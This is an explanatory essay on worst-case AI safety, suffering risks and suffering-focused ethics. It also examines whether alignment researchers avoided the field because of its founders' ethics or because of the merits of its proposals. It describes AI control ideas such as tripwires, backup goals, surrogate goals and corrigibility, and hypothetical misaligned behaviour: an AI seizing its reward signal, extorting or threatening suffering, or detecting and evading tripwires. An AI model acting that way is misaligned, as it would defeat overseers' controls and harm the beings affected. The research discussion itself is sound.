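# Suffering-focused ethics and the reception of worst-case AI safety

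## What worst-case AI safety is and who started it

Worst-case AI safety is a branch of AI safety research that looks for technical ways to keep advanced AI systems from producing suffering on a vast scale. Alignment, a much larger effort, aims instead to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and values people intend. For example, an aligned system asked to cure cancer would look for a cure without experimenting on people without their consent. Researchers in worst-case safety ask what happens if alignment fails or only partly succeeds, and how to rule out the worst outcomes.

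Most of the people who developed worst-case AI safety hold ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering. The terms below come largely from their writings.

### S-risks

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Past wars, famines and factory farming all fall short of this, because they are part of that total. Suffering could reach this scale because the future could be very large. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If a civilisation spread across many stars and even a small fraction of its minds lived in hellish conditions, their combined suffering would be far greater than all the suffering in history.

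A common example is the "suffering subroutine". Suppose a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, pursues some goal unrelated to anyone's welfare and builds enormous numbers of worker programs to help. Pain seems to have evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, so the most efficient worker might be one that feels pain. An AI with no goal of avoiding suffering would have no reason to choose a less efficient design that suffers less. The example depends on whether such programs could suffer, which Sotala and Gloor treat as an open question.

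An s-risk need not make the future bad on balance. Sotala and Gloor distinguish an "astronomical suffering outcome", where the suffering of some part of the population exceeds all the suffering in Earth's past, from a "net suffering outcome", where at some point mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. They add a "pan-generational" version of the latter, where unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live. A galactic civilisation in which one mind in a thousand lives in torment and the rest flourish could be an astronomical suffering outcome without being either of the others.

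Writers in the field do not all use the same standard for what counts as an s-risk. Daniel's 2017 talk *S-risks*, given at a conference of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), required the suffering to be significant relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. By that test, an event worse than all of Earth's history might not count if far greater suffering is expected regardless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the risks by cause: incidental ones are side effects of some large project, agential ones involve deliberate harm, and natural ones arise without anyone's intervention.

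### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, especially severe suffering. Someone with such a view would think it far more urgent to relieve a starving person than to give more intense pleasure to someone whose life is already free of problems. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views, write in their introduction to the subject that no sharp line divides these views from others. The priority can be stronger or weaker, and other things can matter besides suffering.

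The best-known suffering-focused view is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that minimises total suffering and gives happiness no weight of its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the view with a choice between creating a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and creating nothing. A negative utilitarian has to prefer creating nothing, which Hurka calls absurd.

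Many suffering-focused views are not negative utilitarian, and several are not utilitarian at all. Knutsson and Vinding describe "weak negative" views, on which happiness counts but reducing suffering is generally more important. Others treat minimising suffering as a central duty alongside other duties and rights, such as rights that protect life and autonomy. Some stress virtues such as patience and consideration. In 1979, Ohlsson proposed a categorical rule that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if it means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Some people also want politics to put suffering first but leave individuals free to pursue other aims in private life.

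Hurka's example is a weak objection to most of these positions. On a weak negative view, the joy of billions can outweigh a toothache, and Ohlsson's rule does not cover toothaches. Someone with a suffering-focused ethics is therefore not necessarily a negative utilitarian, though the two labels are easy to confuse.

### Gloor's 2016 report

In June 2016 the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), published Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety*, an eight-page report that set out a programme for this kind of work. Gloor (2016) begins by describing how much has to go right for AI to lead to a utopia. The right group has to build the first AI that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. That group needs a satisfactory description of the values it wants the AI to have, and has to know how to program them in. It also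 has to get the AI's decision theory (its rules for choosing between actions) right and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee.

Gloor argued that things can go wrong to very different degrees. In his view, people who care most about preventing suffering should look at the worst outcomes and find practical ways to avoid them, while others continue to aim for the best one. He thought avoiding a subset of outcomes would be easier than achieving one highly specific outcome.

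A fail-safe measure is meant to make the outcome less bad if alignment or control fails. Tobias Baumann, another early researcher in the field, explains the engineering background in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. A hospital's backup generator is an example of redundancy because it takes over when the main power supply fails, while a fire suppression system is fail-safe because its only function is to limit the damage once a fire has started.

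Gloor sorts bad outcomes into three kinds. In the first, the builders keep control and the AI has the goals they wanted, but the goals are bad. The builders might be religious fundamentalists who want to punish sinners, or people who see no reason to care about nonhuman minds. They might give every living human a planet or a galaxy without rules on what happens there, and some of those owners would be psychopaths. Gloor also includes an AI that maximises happiness with no regard for other value systems. It would rather not cause suffering, but it could accept a great deal of it among its construction workers if avoiding it meant less happiness overall.

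The second kind is the near miss, where an AI is aligned almost correctly. Its builders might try to describe human-like beings and good conditions for them, but describe bad conditions by mistake. If the AI's goal is to create as many of these beings as possible, it fills the universe with misery. Sotala and Gloor later gave a starker example, in which an AI that contains a full representation of human values, V, is only a small change away from one that maximises the opposite, −V. An AI with no representation of human values could not go wrong in that way.

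The third kind is uncontrolled AI, which has goals that nobody intended. Suffering is then mostly a by-product. Besides the suffering subroutines, Gloor lists detailed simulations of evolution that the AI might run for scientific purposes, and war between AIs that meet in space.

Gloor also tentatively concludes that uncontrolled AIs with easily satisfied goals would be worse than others and are the ones to steer away from. A "paperclip maximiser", a stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, has a reason to run few simulations, because each one uses up matter that could have become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no such reason. It could spend nearly all its resources on simulations, defences and research, which is where Gloor expects the suffering to occur. He notes, however, that AIs with easily satisfied goals might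 also be easier to bargain with.

Gloor's proposals follow from this scheme. To guard against controlled AI with bad goals, he suggests spreading better values, promoting cooperation between value systems, and funding whichever AI project has the best values, but he does not count these as fail-safe measures.

- **Differential progress.** Researchers would solve first the problems that lead to the worst near misses, so that later advances in alignment do not carry AI into the dangerous zone of being nearly right. They might compare ways of specifying an AI's values by asking how bad the result would be if each one failed at its weakest point.
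- **Safety work where failure would be worst.** Researchers would identify the approach to building AI whose loss of control would cause the most suffering, and develop control or shutdown methods for that approach. Gloor's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal. A very capable system of this type might seize its own reward signal and then have almost nothing left to want, like the paperclip protector.
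- **Backup goals.** The AI would have a second, simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one does not meet certain safety criteria. The difficulty is to choose criteria that people with different values can accept, and to make sure the switch happens when it should and not otherwise.
- **Dummy goals.** During early testing, researchers would give AI systems goals that are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress by, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent in the middle of a test.

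Two of these proposals depend on opposite assumptions about whether near misses are worse than uncontrolled AI. Differential progress is most valuable if they are. One of Gloor's arguments for working on the most dangerous approaches, that someone trying to reduce suffering can accept fairly rough methods of control, holds only if uncontrolled AI is worse. Gloor does not settle which is worse. He explains that FRI had spent its early years on whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for reducing suffering, and had come to think it more useful to break AI safety into parts and support those that clearly help.

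The backup goal also turned out to need more care than it first seemed to. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that if one of several superintelligences has the obvious backup goal, reducing suffering, the others have a reason to create suffering, or threaten to, in order to coerce it.

The report lists research ideas and the reasons for them. It contains no experiments or formal results. Gloor calls the ideas preliminary, and he later came to doubt most of them. He did think that people with almost any values could accept the fail-safe measures, and much of the later argument about the field's reception depends on that claim.

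### Baumann's definition

The name "worst-case AI safety" comes from Baumann. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), he defines it as AI safety focused on reducing s-risks, and notes that others had called the same idea suffering-focused AI safety. He restricts the term to technical measures. This excludes advocacy for better values, which was part of Gloor's programme, though Baumann thinks such advocacy may be just as useful.

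Baumann gives worst-case AI safety two aims. The first is to keep an advanced AI from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to its other goals. The second is to keep conflicts between AIs, or between AIs and humans, from escalating into disaster. Because an AI could extort others or be extorted, the second aim would require designers to remove other agents' reasons to threaten the AI with suffering, and also to keep the AI from making such threats or carrying them out.

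Fail-safe AI overlaps with worst-case AI safety but is not identical to it. Baumann illustrates the difference with surrogate goals, an idea he had written up in February 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that designers give an AI so that anyone threatening it will target something harmless instead of what really matters. For example, the designers of an AI that protects human welfare could make it care just as strongly about the survival of some worthless object. An extortionist could then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. This would reduce s-risks in an aligned AI, so it belongs to worst-case AI safety, but it is not a fail-safe measure because alignment has not failed.

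Some fail-safe measures also help with ordinary alignment, although Baumann thinks their use there is limited. If designers block one harmful behaviour, a capable AI may switch to the nearest behaviour they forgot to block. This is a serious problem for alignment because the substitute is probably not what people wanted either. Worst-case safety only requires the substitute to involve less suffering, so a collection of imperfect barriers is more useful for that purpose.

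Baumann's post on focus areas describes several such barriers. One is a tripwire, which presents the AI with a tempting opportunity, such as gaining power through extortion, and shuts it down if it makes the attempt. Another uses competing teams of AI systems, in which one team proposes plans to a human judge, a second looks for flaws in them, and a third looks only for ways the plans could lead to an s-risk. Some proposals would need a way to detect suffering, and Baumann mentions a system from Cambridge that assesses pain in sheep. He warns that many of the ideas, perhaps all, may be infeasible, and that a superintelligent AI could probably recognise a tripwire.

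Alignment researchers also use "worst-case" to mean assuming that an adversary is working against the system, or that the problem takes its hardest form. A safety method that works under that assumption should also work in easier cases. Baumann uses the term for the outcomes a method is meant to prevent, rather than for the difficulty of the test it has to pass.

### The founders and their organisations

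Gloor credits the central idea of his report to Brian Tomasik, a computer scientist who had been publishing essays on reducing suffering since 2006. Tomasik helped to found FRI in July 2013, while he was still an engineer at Microsoft. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records that volunteers did all the work in the first year and that expenses in 2014 were 28,422 US dollars. Gloor's *Our Mission* describes FRI's purpose as research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. FRI became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, and took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. CLR has been an independent charity based in London since the end of 2021.

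In 2020 Baumann and Vinding founded a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, whose top priority is avoiding worst-case futures. The circle was small. Baumann was also a trustee of CLR, as was Max Daniel, who had given the 2017 talk on s-risks, and Vinding's co-author Knutsson had commented on Gloor's report.

The work developed alongside the alignment field and in contact with it. Gloor drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on technical papers about shutting AI systems down safely. The people he thanks for feedback include Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI. In 2015, Gloor's co-author Kaj Sotala received one of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, according to Timelines. These contacts show that some alignment researchers knew of the work early on, but not that they thought it worth doing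 themselves.

Baumann wrote in 2018 that worst-case AI safety was about as neglected as a field can be, and that it would probably stay far more neglected than alignment, because companies profit from AI that does what its users want and earn nothing from precautions against s-risks. This economic explanation leaves open whether researchers, funders and laboratories have also kept away because of the founders' ethics, or because they examined the proposals and found them weak or the dangers improbable. If the founders' ethics was an obstacle, it is also unclear whether speaking of fail-safe measures and worst cases instead of suffering helped, or only changed the terminology.

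## The view that suffering-focused origins put alignment researchers off

One explanation for the small size of worst-case AI safety is that alignment researchers were wary of the people who proposed it. If so, the quality of the proposals hardly mattered. A researcher who had never read about tripwires or backup goals might still know that their proponents prioritized reducing suffering, and might suspect that they would prefer an empty universe to a flawed one. This suspicion comes from an old argument in moral philosophy, and a real disagreement about human extinction made it more believable. Some of the founders worried that it would make alignment researchers distrust them.

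### The world destruction argument

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart named this principle in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) and raised an objection that its supporters have had to answer ever since.

Smart imagines a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die of natural causes, and killing everyone would prevent that and all later human suffering. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so it makes ending human life the ruler's duty. Smart thinks this would plainly be wicked and that the theory must therefore be wrong. Even if life were good on the whole, a single future headache would be enough to make the killing a duty,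 because the theory gives no weight to the happiness that people would lose.

Smart considered whether Popper's two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, would stop the ruler, and he thought they would not. In his view, the reason to resist even a kindly tyrant is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the ruler has acted. Smart did grant that negative utilitarianism has some merit as a political principle, because people agree more readily about what is bad than about what is good.

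The most common argument against negative utilitarianism, according to Knutsson (2019) in *The world destruction argument*, is that it implies one should destroy the world if one could. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in 1955, against his own moral theory. In the 2010s it reached the effective altruism movement, which had close ties to alignment research. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". Ord had helped found the movement, so his opinion carried weight there. Knutsson points out that phrases like this portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics, in addition to criticizing their theory. Someone who works on alignment to protect humanity would have an obvious reason to avoid such people.

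A researcher who concludes that someone is dangerous because they put suffering first has to assume that the person is a strict negative utilitarian, that the theory favours an empty world, and that the person would act on it.

The first assumption is often false, since many suffering-focused views also value happiness or, as Knutsson and Vinding mention, aim to reduce injustice. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist illustrate how much these views can differ. Knutsson lists them among those who endorse the world destruction argument, yet the Center for Reducing Suffering, in a reply to Ord, quotes them as calling themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family". These positions are consistent because the argument applies only to strict negative utilitarianism.

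But some people close to the field do hold the strict view. Knutsson, who had commented on Gloor's 2016 report, writes that he finds it appealing to give no moral weight to positive well-being. He says he has never had an experience he would describe as better than neutral, and that his main feeling after a major accomplishment has been relief. An alignment researcher who associated the field with strict negative utilitarianism was overgeneralising from a real connection.

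Knutsson accepts that negative utilitarianism could require killing everyone in some imaginable situations, but replies that traditional utilitarianism could too. Traditional utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who were happier overall, doing so would be right on this view. The table gives invented amounts for three possible futures.

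| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Humanity ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happier beings replace humanity | 150 | 20 | 130 |

A negative utilitarian prefers that humanity ends, because that outcome has the lowest figure for suffering. A traditional utilitarian prefers that other beings replace humanity, because that outcome has the highest figure in the last column. If the only options were continuing and replacement, the negative utilitarian would let humanity continue, while the traditional utilitarian would still choose replacement.

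A traditional utilitarian might answer that such cases are rarer for their theory than for its rival. Knutsson replies that nobody has given a clear way to count possible situations. Another answer is that a good person would develop habits and feelings that rule out mass killing, whatever the result of the calculation. Knutsson thinks this fails for both theories, because the act would still be right under either one. He finds the traditional theory's conclusion harder to accept. Killing to prevent something worse, as when someone puts down a badly injured animal, seems to him less objectionable than killing to make room for extra happiness.

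This comparison does not make negative utilitarianism plausible, since anyone who is certain that killing everyone would be wrong can reject both theories. But it does seem to have persuaded some opponents that the argument gives no reason to choose one over the other. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* reports that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of the theory, grants that many common objections "have little force" when comparing the two. Gustafsson then offered new objections that he believes apply only to negative utilitarianism, but the Center disputes this. Others have tried to change the theory. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) defines what is bad in terms of frustrated needs, so as to avoid the conclusion that morality requires the end of all sentient life.

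Knutsson's reply does less to counter a bad reputation, because an alignment researcher deciding whom to work with is not choosing between two moral theories. Traditional utilitarians who work on AI safety generally want humanity to survive, and few people worry about what their theory implies about replacing humanity with hypothetical beings. Knutsson notes that academic writers have barely mentioned the replacement argument since the philosopher Dale Jamieson discussed it in 1984, but have continued to cite the world destruction argument. As a result, negative utilitarians, unlike traditional ones, have a reputation for wanting to end the world.

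The reputation may also discourage people from correcting it. In its reply to Ord, the Center for Reducing Suffering says that expressing such views "could be bad for one's social life and career". If people with moderate suffering-focused views keep quiet for this reason, their colleagues will mostly hear about the strict ones.

### A real disagreement about extinction

A researcher who dismissed the philosophical argument could still find that suffering-focused colleagues had different priorities. Gloor explained these priorities in a later essay on what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice put preventing very bad futures first, and upside-focused views, which put securing very good ones first.

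Whether someone is upside-focused or downside-focused depends on their forecasts as well as their values. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally will usually be upside-focused, because a flourishing civilisation spread over many galaxies could contain so much happiness. The same person would become downside-focused if they had good reason to expect a terrible future that could not be turned into a good one. Gloor guesses, very roughly, that a view becomes downside-focused once it counts extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as extreme happiness. He warns that neither has proper units of measurement and that such numbers deserve a lot of caution.

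The two sides disagree most sharply about human extinction. For an upside-focused person, it could mean losing nearly all the value the future might have held. Gloor argues that for a downside-focused person the matter is much less clear. As far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the observable universe takes place on Earth. There could be vastly more if humans or their machines settled other planets, and extinction would make that less likely. If humanity survived, it might also prevent suffering elsewhere, but Gloor gives this less weight because the universe appears to be empty.

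Gloor estimates that large catastrophes unrelated to AI have an 80 to 93 per cent chance of merely delaying space settlement, since survivors would probably rebuild. The new civilisation might have worse values or more dangerous politics than the present one, so preventing the catastrophe could reduce s-risks. But he also estimates that preventing every such catastrophe would make space settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely, which could increase s-risks. He tentatively concludes that the second effect is larger. Reducing extinction risks from causes other than AI is therefore unpromising for downside-focused people, and some ways of doing it may even be harmful by their standards.

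Gloor told a commenter that extinction was the part of the essay he knew least about, and that he was mostly relying on people who had studied it more to judge the likelihood of recovery. He also wrote that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risks. In his view, morality includes respecting other people's goals as well as caring about suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. He thought supporting efforts to prevent extinction could be part of a fair compromise.

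He reaches a different conclusion about AI. A nuclear war would set technology back, but a misaligned superintelligence would probably continue to advance it and spread through space in pursuit of its own goals. Even if the AI caused human extinction, a vast increase in suffering might well follow. Alignment could prevent most of that suffering, so a downside-focused person has a strong reason to support it, though they may see little reason to work against other extinction risks.

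The main complication is that progress in alignment also makes near misses more likely. Gloor thinks most near misses would cause no more suffering than an ordinary misaligned AI, though a few could cause far more. The gamble is probably worth taking for someone who cares as much about achieving utopia as about avoiding disaster, but it is harder to judge for someone who mainly cares about avoiding disaster. Overall, Gloor estimates that alignment work is about neutral or slightly good for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to near misses, and very good if they take strong precautions against them.

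The precautions he recommends would be familiar to any alignment researcher. He wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. He supports research on how AI systems make decisions and bargain with each other. He also suggests first building limited systems that would reduce the pressure to race ahead without needing a complete description of human values. He expected the two sides to agree a good deal about which approaches were best, at least while the field did not feel it was running out of time. If it did, he thought their differences might grow.

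Colleagues could easily remember the conclusion about extinction and miss the one about alignment. People often describe alignment as a way of reducing extinction risk, so someone who hears that Gloor's group considers extinction-risk reduction unpromising may assume this includes alignment. The conclusion about extinction is also short and disturbing, while the one about alignment is qualified by a "probably" and a warning about near misses. Gloor's organisation also had early doubts about AI safety as a whole, which would not have reassured anyone.

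A discussion under the essay shows how this can happen. One reader objected that Gloor's category combined views with very different implications, and suggested that the strictest negative utilitarians should perhaps be trying to blow up the world, while milder ones might want humanity to survive and spread. The point about classification was reasonable, but the reader had also returned to Smart's argument, even though the essay opposes increasing extinction risk and supports alignment. Gloor answered that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts because of a difference in values. He added that two people with identical values could be in the same position if one became more pessimistic about the future, and that sabotage would be a mistake for them too.

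Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had read the essay carefully. An upside-focused researcher can be right that a colleague is unsure whether humanity's survival is good news. The two may agree on nearly every technical question and still want different things from the long-term future.

### Whether colleagues could trust them

By 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation was concerned enough about mistrust to write communication guidelines for people who shared its focus on suffering. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, describe a set of beliefs that they call NNT and consider particularly likely to lead to harmful behaviour:

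- Negative future: on its present course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: people should always do what seems best from their own narrow perspective, even if it breaks common-sense rules or goes against what most others want.
- Taking ideas seriously: people should act on their explicit beliefs and goals, literally and in unconventional ways if necessary.

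A pessimist who follows ordinary moral rules threatens nobody, but someone who holds all three beliefs might decide to obstruct the people trying to protect humanity's future. Vollmer and colleagues say the combination makes this much more likely, though not inevitable, since it depends on what else the person believes.

They did not want to discourage the third belief in general, because it is a core idea of effective altruism. This may help explain why Smart's argument caused more unease there than in a philosophy department. Philosophers discuss many theories with alarming implications, and nobody expects them to act on them. Effective altruists change careers and give away large parts of their income because an argument convinced them, so their colleagues had some reason to wonder whether they might also act on an argument like Smart's.

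Vollmer and colleagues expected to be "excluded from the most valuable networks and work on AI alignment" if their community came to promote these beliefs. They attributed this to mistrust of their community, or of what others perceived to be their community. They also feared losing donors and talented recruits, and wrote that becoming a despised group would make any future work impossible. They thought careful communication could instead bring regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, more access to large donors and advice from senior people.

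This is some of the best evidence that the field's ethical origins were an obstacle. Its writers knew the networks concerned, and they were writing for their own community and asked readers not to share the document without permission. But they were predicting what would happen if certain beliefs spread, and did not describe a case in which alignment researchers had excluded anyone. They also wanted readers to follow the guidelines, which gave them a reason to emphasise the danger. In the same document they reported that other organisations concerned with the long-term future had been very cooperative and were taking concrete steps to support work on s-risks.

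Vollmer and colleagues add that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. These researchers don't hold the first of the three beliefs, so the label NNT doesn't fit them. But the guidelines acknowledge that if the future will probably be good, the best case for concentrating on s-risks depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people already work on them. The founders could truthfully tell colleagues that they were not pessimists, but they then found it harder to explain their priorities without mentioning their ethics.

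Some people state their distrust openly. One commenter on an online forum wrote that negative utilitarianism is quite dangerous to his values whenever one person has much more power than everyone else. He said that he values life far more than he disvalues suffering, and would rather have a world of moderately suffering people than no people. He described himself as a genetic engineer, so his comment is weak evidence of how common this distrust is among alignment researchers. His reasoning is still relevant to them because they expect advanced AI to give great power to whoever controls it. He also wrote that he did not want any single person to have a veto over humanity's future, an objection that would also apply to people with other moral views.

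Suffering-focused writers usually respond by arguing for moral cooperation, which means respecting and helping with other people's goals even when one does not share them. Vollmer and colleagues argue that an attempt to end or restrict human civilisation would very probably fail or backfire, could increase suffering, and would destroy the trust that their own work depends on. Even someone who cared only about suffering would therefore have good reasons not to interfere with other people's hopes for the future. In another forum discussion, a critic of negative utilitarianism thought the theory was even further from most people's values than other kinds of utilitarianism, but that the hostility this provokes gives its supporters a reason to reduce conflict, for instance by visibly refraining from seeking unaccountable power.

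A wary colleague might not find this enough, because people who cooperate only to serve their own aims could stop once they no longer need anyone's help. Smart made almost the same objection to Popper's principles in 1958, saying that the usual reasons for resisting tyranny disappear if there is no long run. An AI with decisive power over the world would put whoever controlled it in a similar situation.

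How well this objection works depends on why a person cooperates. It is strongest against a strict negative utilitarian who cooperates only as a strategy. It does not apply to Gloor's position, in which respect for other people's goals is part of morality, or to suffering-focused views that include rights against being killed. It does apply to a traditional utilitarian who would cooperate only while it produced the most happiness. If alignment researchers trust traditional utilitarians of this kind and not their suffering-focused colleagues, the logic of the two theories cannot fully explain why. The researchers may be judging by reputation, or may feel safer with someone whose theory usually favours human survival.

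The guidelines reject violence on principle as well as for strategic reasons. Vollmer and colleagues call it "simply unacceptable", regardless of anyone's calculations, and say that people who commit or advocate it are not welcome in the community. They ask readers to report anyone who does, and state that they knew of no specific cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2023) has also published an essay collection that includes "Why altruists should be cooperative".

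The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 may have made the association harder to escape. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on an anonymous website that appeared to be connected to the attack. ASIS International's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack* (2025) noted that the site cited negative utilitarianism among several fringe philosophies, though the FBI had not confirmed who made the site. Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) identifies the attacker's ideology as efilism, a fringe online movement that considers the extermination of all conscious life desirable, and does not mention negative utilitarianism.

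## The view that researchers decline the work on its merits

An alignment researcher who has nothing against suffering-focused colleagues might still choose not to join them because they think s-risks are very unlikely, doubt that the proposals would work, or believe that ordinary alignment research already does most of what is needed to prevent s-risks. If reasons like these explain why the field is small, the founders' ethics is not the cause, and more careful language would have attracted few additional researchers.

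### Christiano's estimate

In 2017 someone posted Daniel's talk on s-risks to LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. One reader, shaken by the talk, argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from then on.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied that, at a rough guess, s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, of which human extinction is the main example. He also guessed that the available ways of reducing s-risks directly were perhaps 10 times less effective.

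Suppose a certain amount of alignment work lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The same amount of work on s-risks would lower their probability by only 0.001 percentage points, because s-risks are a hundredth as likely as extinction and the work removes a tenth as large a share of the risk. Work on s-risks therefore does more good only if averting the worst outcome counts more than 1,000 times as much as averting extinction.

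| How many times as bad as extinction the worst outcome counts | Value of s-risk work, if extinction work is worth 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Extinction work, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | S-risk work, by a factor of 1,000 |

The weight in the first column compares whole outcomes, whereas Gloor's rough figure of 100 for downside-focused views compares extreme suffering with extreme happiness.

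Someone in the top row can turn down s-risk work without any distaste for its founders, since Christiano's estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 to change the choice. Someone in the bottom row can accept the same estimates and reach the opposite conclusion. Christiano himself said that anyone who really held the million-to-one weight should mostly be concerned with s-risks. The estimates are enough to decide the question only for people whose weight is already well above or below 1,000, and that weight is at least partly an ethical judgement. Baumann made a similar point a year later in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, calling the choice between alignment and worst-case safety "mainly a normative question".

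Christiano did not accept the million-to-one weight, however, partly for a mathematical reason. People who are unsure about ethics sometimes average the weights that different moral views give, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose someone is evenly split between a view on which the worst outcome is two million times as bad as extinction and a view on which the two are equally bad. If extinction is assigned a value of 1 on both views, the worst outcome averages about a million. If the worst outcome is assigned a value of 1 instead, extinction averages about one half, so the worst outcome is only about twice as bad. The first calculation puts the person far above the threshold and the second far below it, even though their beliefs haven't changed. Christiano credited an essay by Brian Tomasik, one of FRI's founders, with explaining the mistake.

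The weight also depends on facts about future minds. The reader had argued that pain is easy to produce, while the things people value are complicated and need much more than pleasure. Christiano guessed that there was a better than 25 per cent chance that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. Carl Shulman, another participant, explained why present experience might mislead people about this. Animals do not seek ways to increase their own pain, so there was no selection pressure to make that difficult. They do seek easy pleasures, and they evolved boredom, satiety and tolerance to drugs, which limit those pleasures. This makes it easier today to torture someone than to make them ecstatic, but Shulman thought the difference could disappear if engineers had full control over how a mind works. Two researchers with the same values could end up in different rows of the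 table because they disagree about this.

Christiano still thought that research to understand s-risks better and look for new interventions was much more attractive than any existing intervention, and probably worth some resources even for people who weigh suffering and happiness in the ordinary way. One of his reasons concerned the founders' ethics. If only suffering-focused people did this research, they would have a stronger incentive to spread their moral views, and he considered that relatively bad for people with more conventional views. He suggested a compromise in which everyone spends a little time on s-risks and suffering-focused altruists "do less stuff that tends to lead to the destruction of the world". Sotala accepted in a lighthearted reply.

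The clearest numerical case for declining the work on its merits is a forum comment by Christiano, who also had some of the wariness described earlier. He did not derive the figures, and the second one referred to the interventions available in 2017. If researchers found ways of reducing s-risks that were as effective as alignment work, the threshold would fall from 1,000 to 100. One writer who disagrees with the sceptics reports hearing that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction, which would lower the threshold by another factor of ten.

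### How likely s-risks are

People who think s-risks are unlikely usually argue that they seem to require a very particular kind of AI. A commenter under the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* summarises the argument. If an AI's goals were picked at random, very few of the possible goals would lead to astronomically bad outcomes or astronomically good ones, but powerful people are trying to bring about the good outcomes and nobody is aiming for the bad ones.

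Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, made a related argument in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He calls a catastrophe "hyperexistential" if an AI does something worse than quickly killing everyone. He thinks most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills people, and that far fewer would lead it to seek out the very worst outcomes. He still wanted designers to keep AI well away from those outcomes, because they would be so bad that even a tiny probability is worth reducing.

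Another forum commenter argues that an AI would maximise the opposite of human values only if alignment succeeded to an extreme degree, the design was vulnerable to a reversed sign, and the sign then flipped. If, for illustration, each step had a one-in-ten chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. He also expects an AI that simulates people for research to devote little of its computing power to this and to stop before long. On extortion, he argues that nobody would have a reason to threaten an AI built to ignore threats.

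These arguments are stronger against outcomes that an AI brings about on purpose than against by-products such as suffering subroutines. Christiano did not think by-products mattered much. He thought even a negative utilitarian should care only about "optimized suffering", presumably because an AI trying to cause suffering could produce far more of it with the same resources. Conflict was the only specific scenario in Daniel's talk that made sense to him as a cause of optimized suffering. People therefore disagree about the probability partly because they disagree about which outcomes to count. Someone who includes by-products will estimate a higher probability of a less severe outcome.

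David Althaus, who had written about s-risks with Gloor, argued in the 2017 discussion that bad futures are easier to reach than good ones, because a good future has to avoid pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and much else, while a single serious failure can be enough for a dystopia. This is a fair reason to expect more dystopias than utopias. It is little help in judging whether dystopia is more likely than extinction, which also takes only one serious failure.

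Alignment researchers have continued to treat extinction as the main danger. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They discuss other scenarios mainly to explain why those are unlikely and why most would still be catastrophic. Their argument is about whether humans survive, so it counts more against s-risks with human victims than against s-risks in which an AI creates new minds that suffer.

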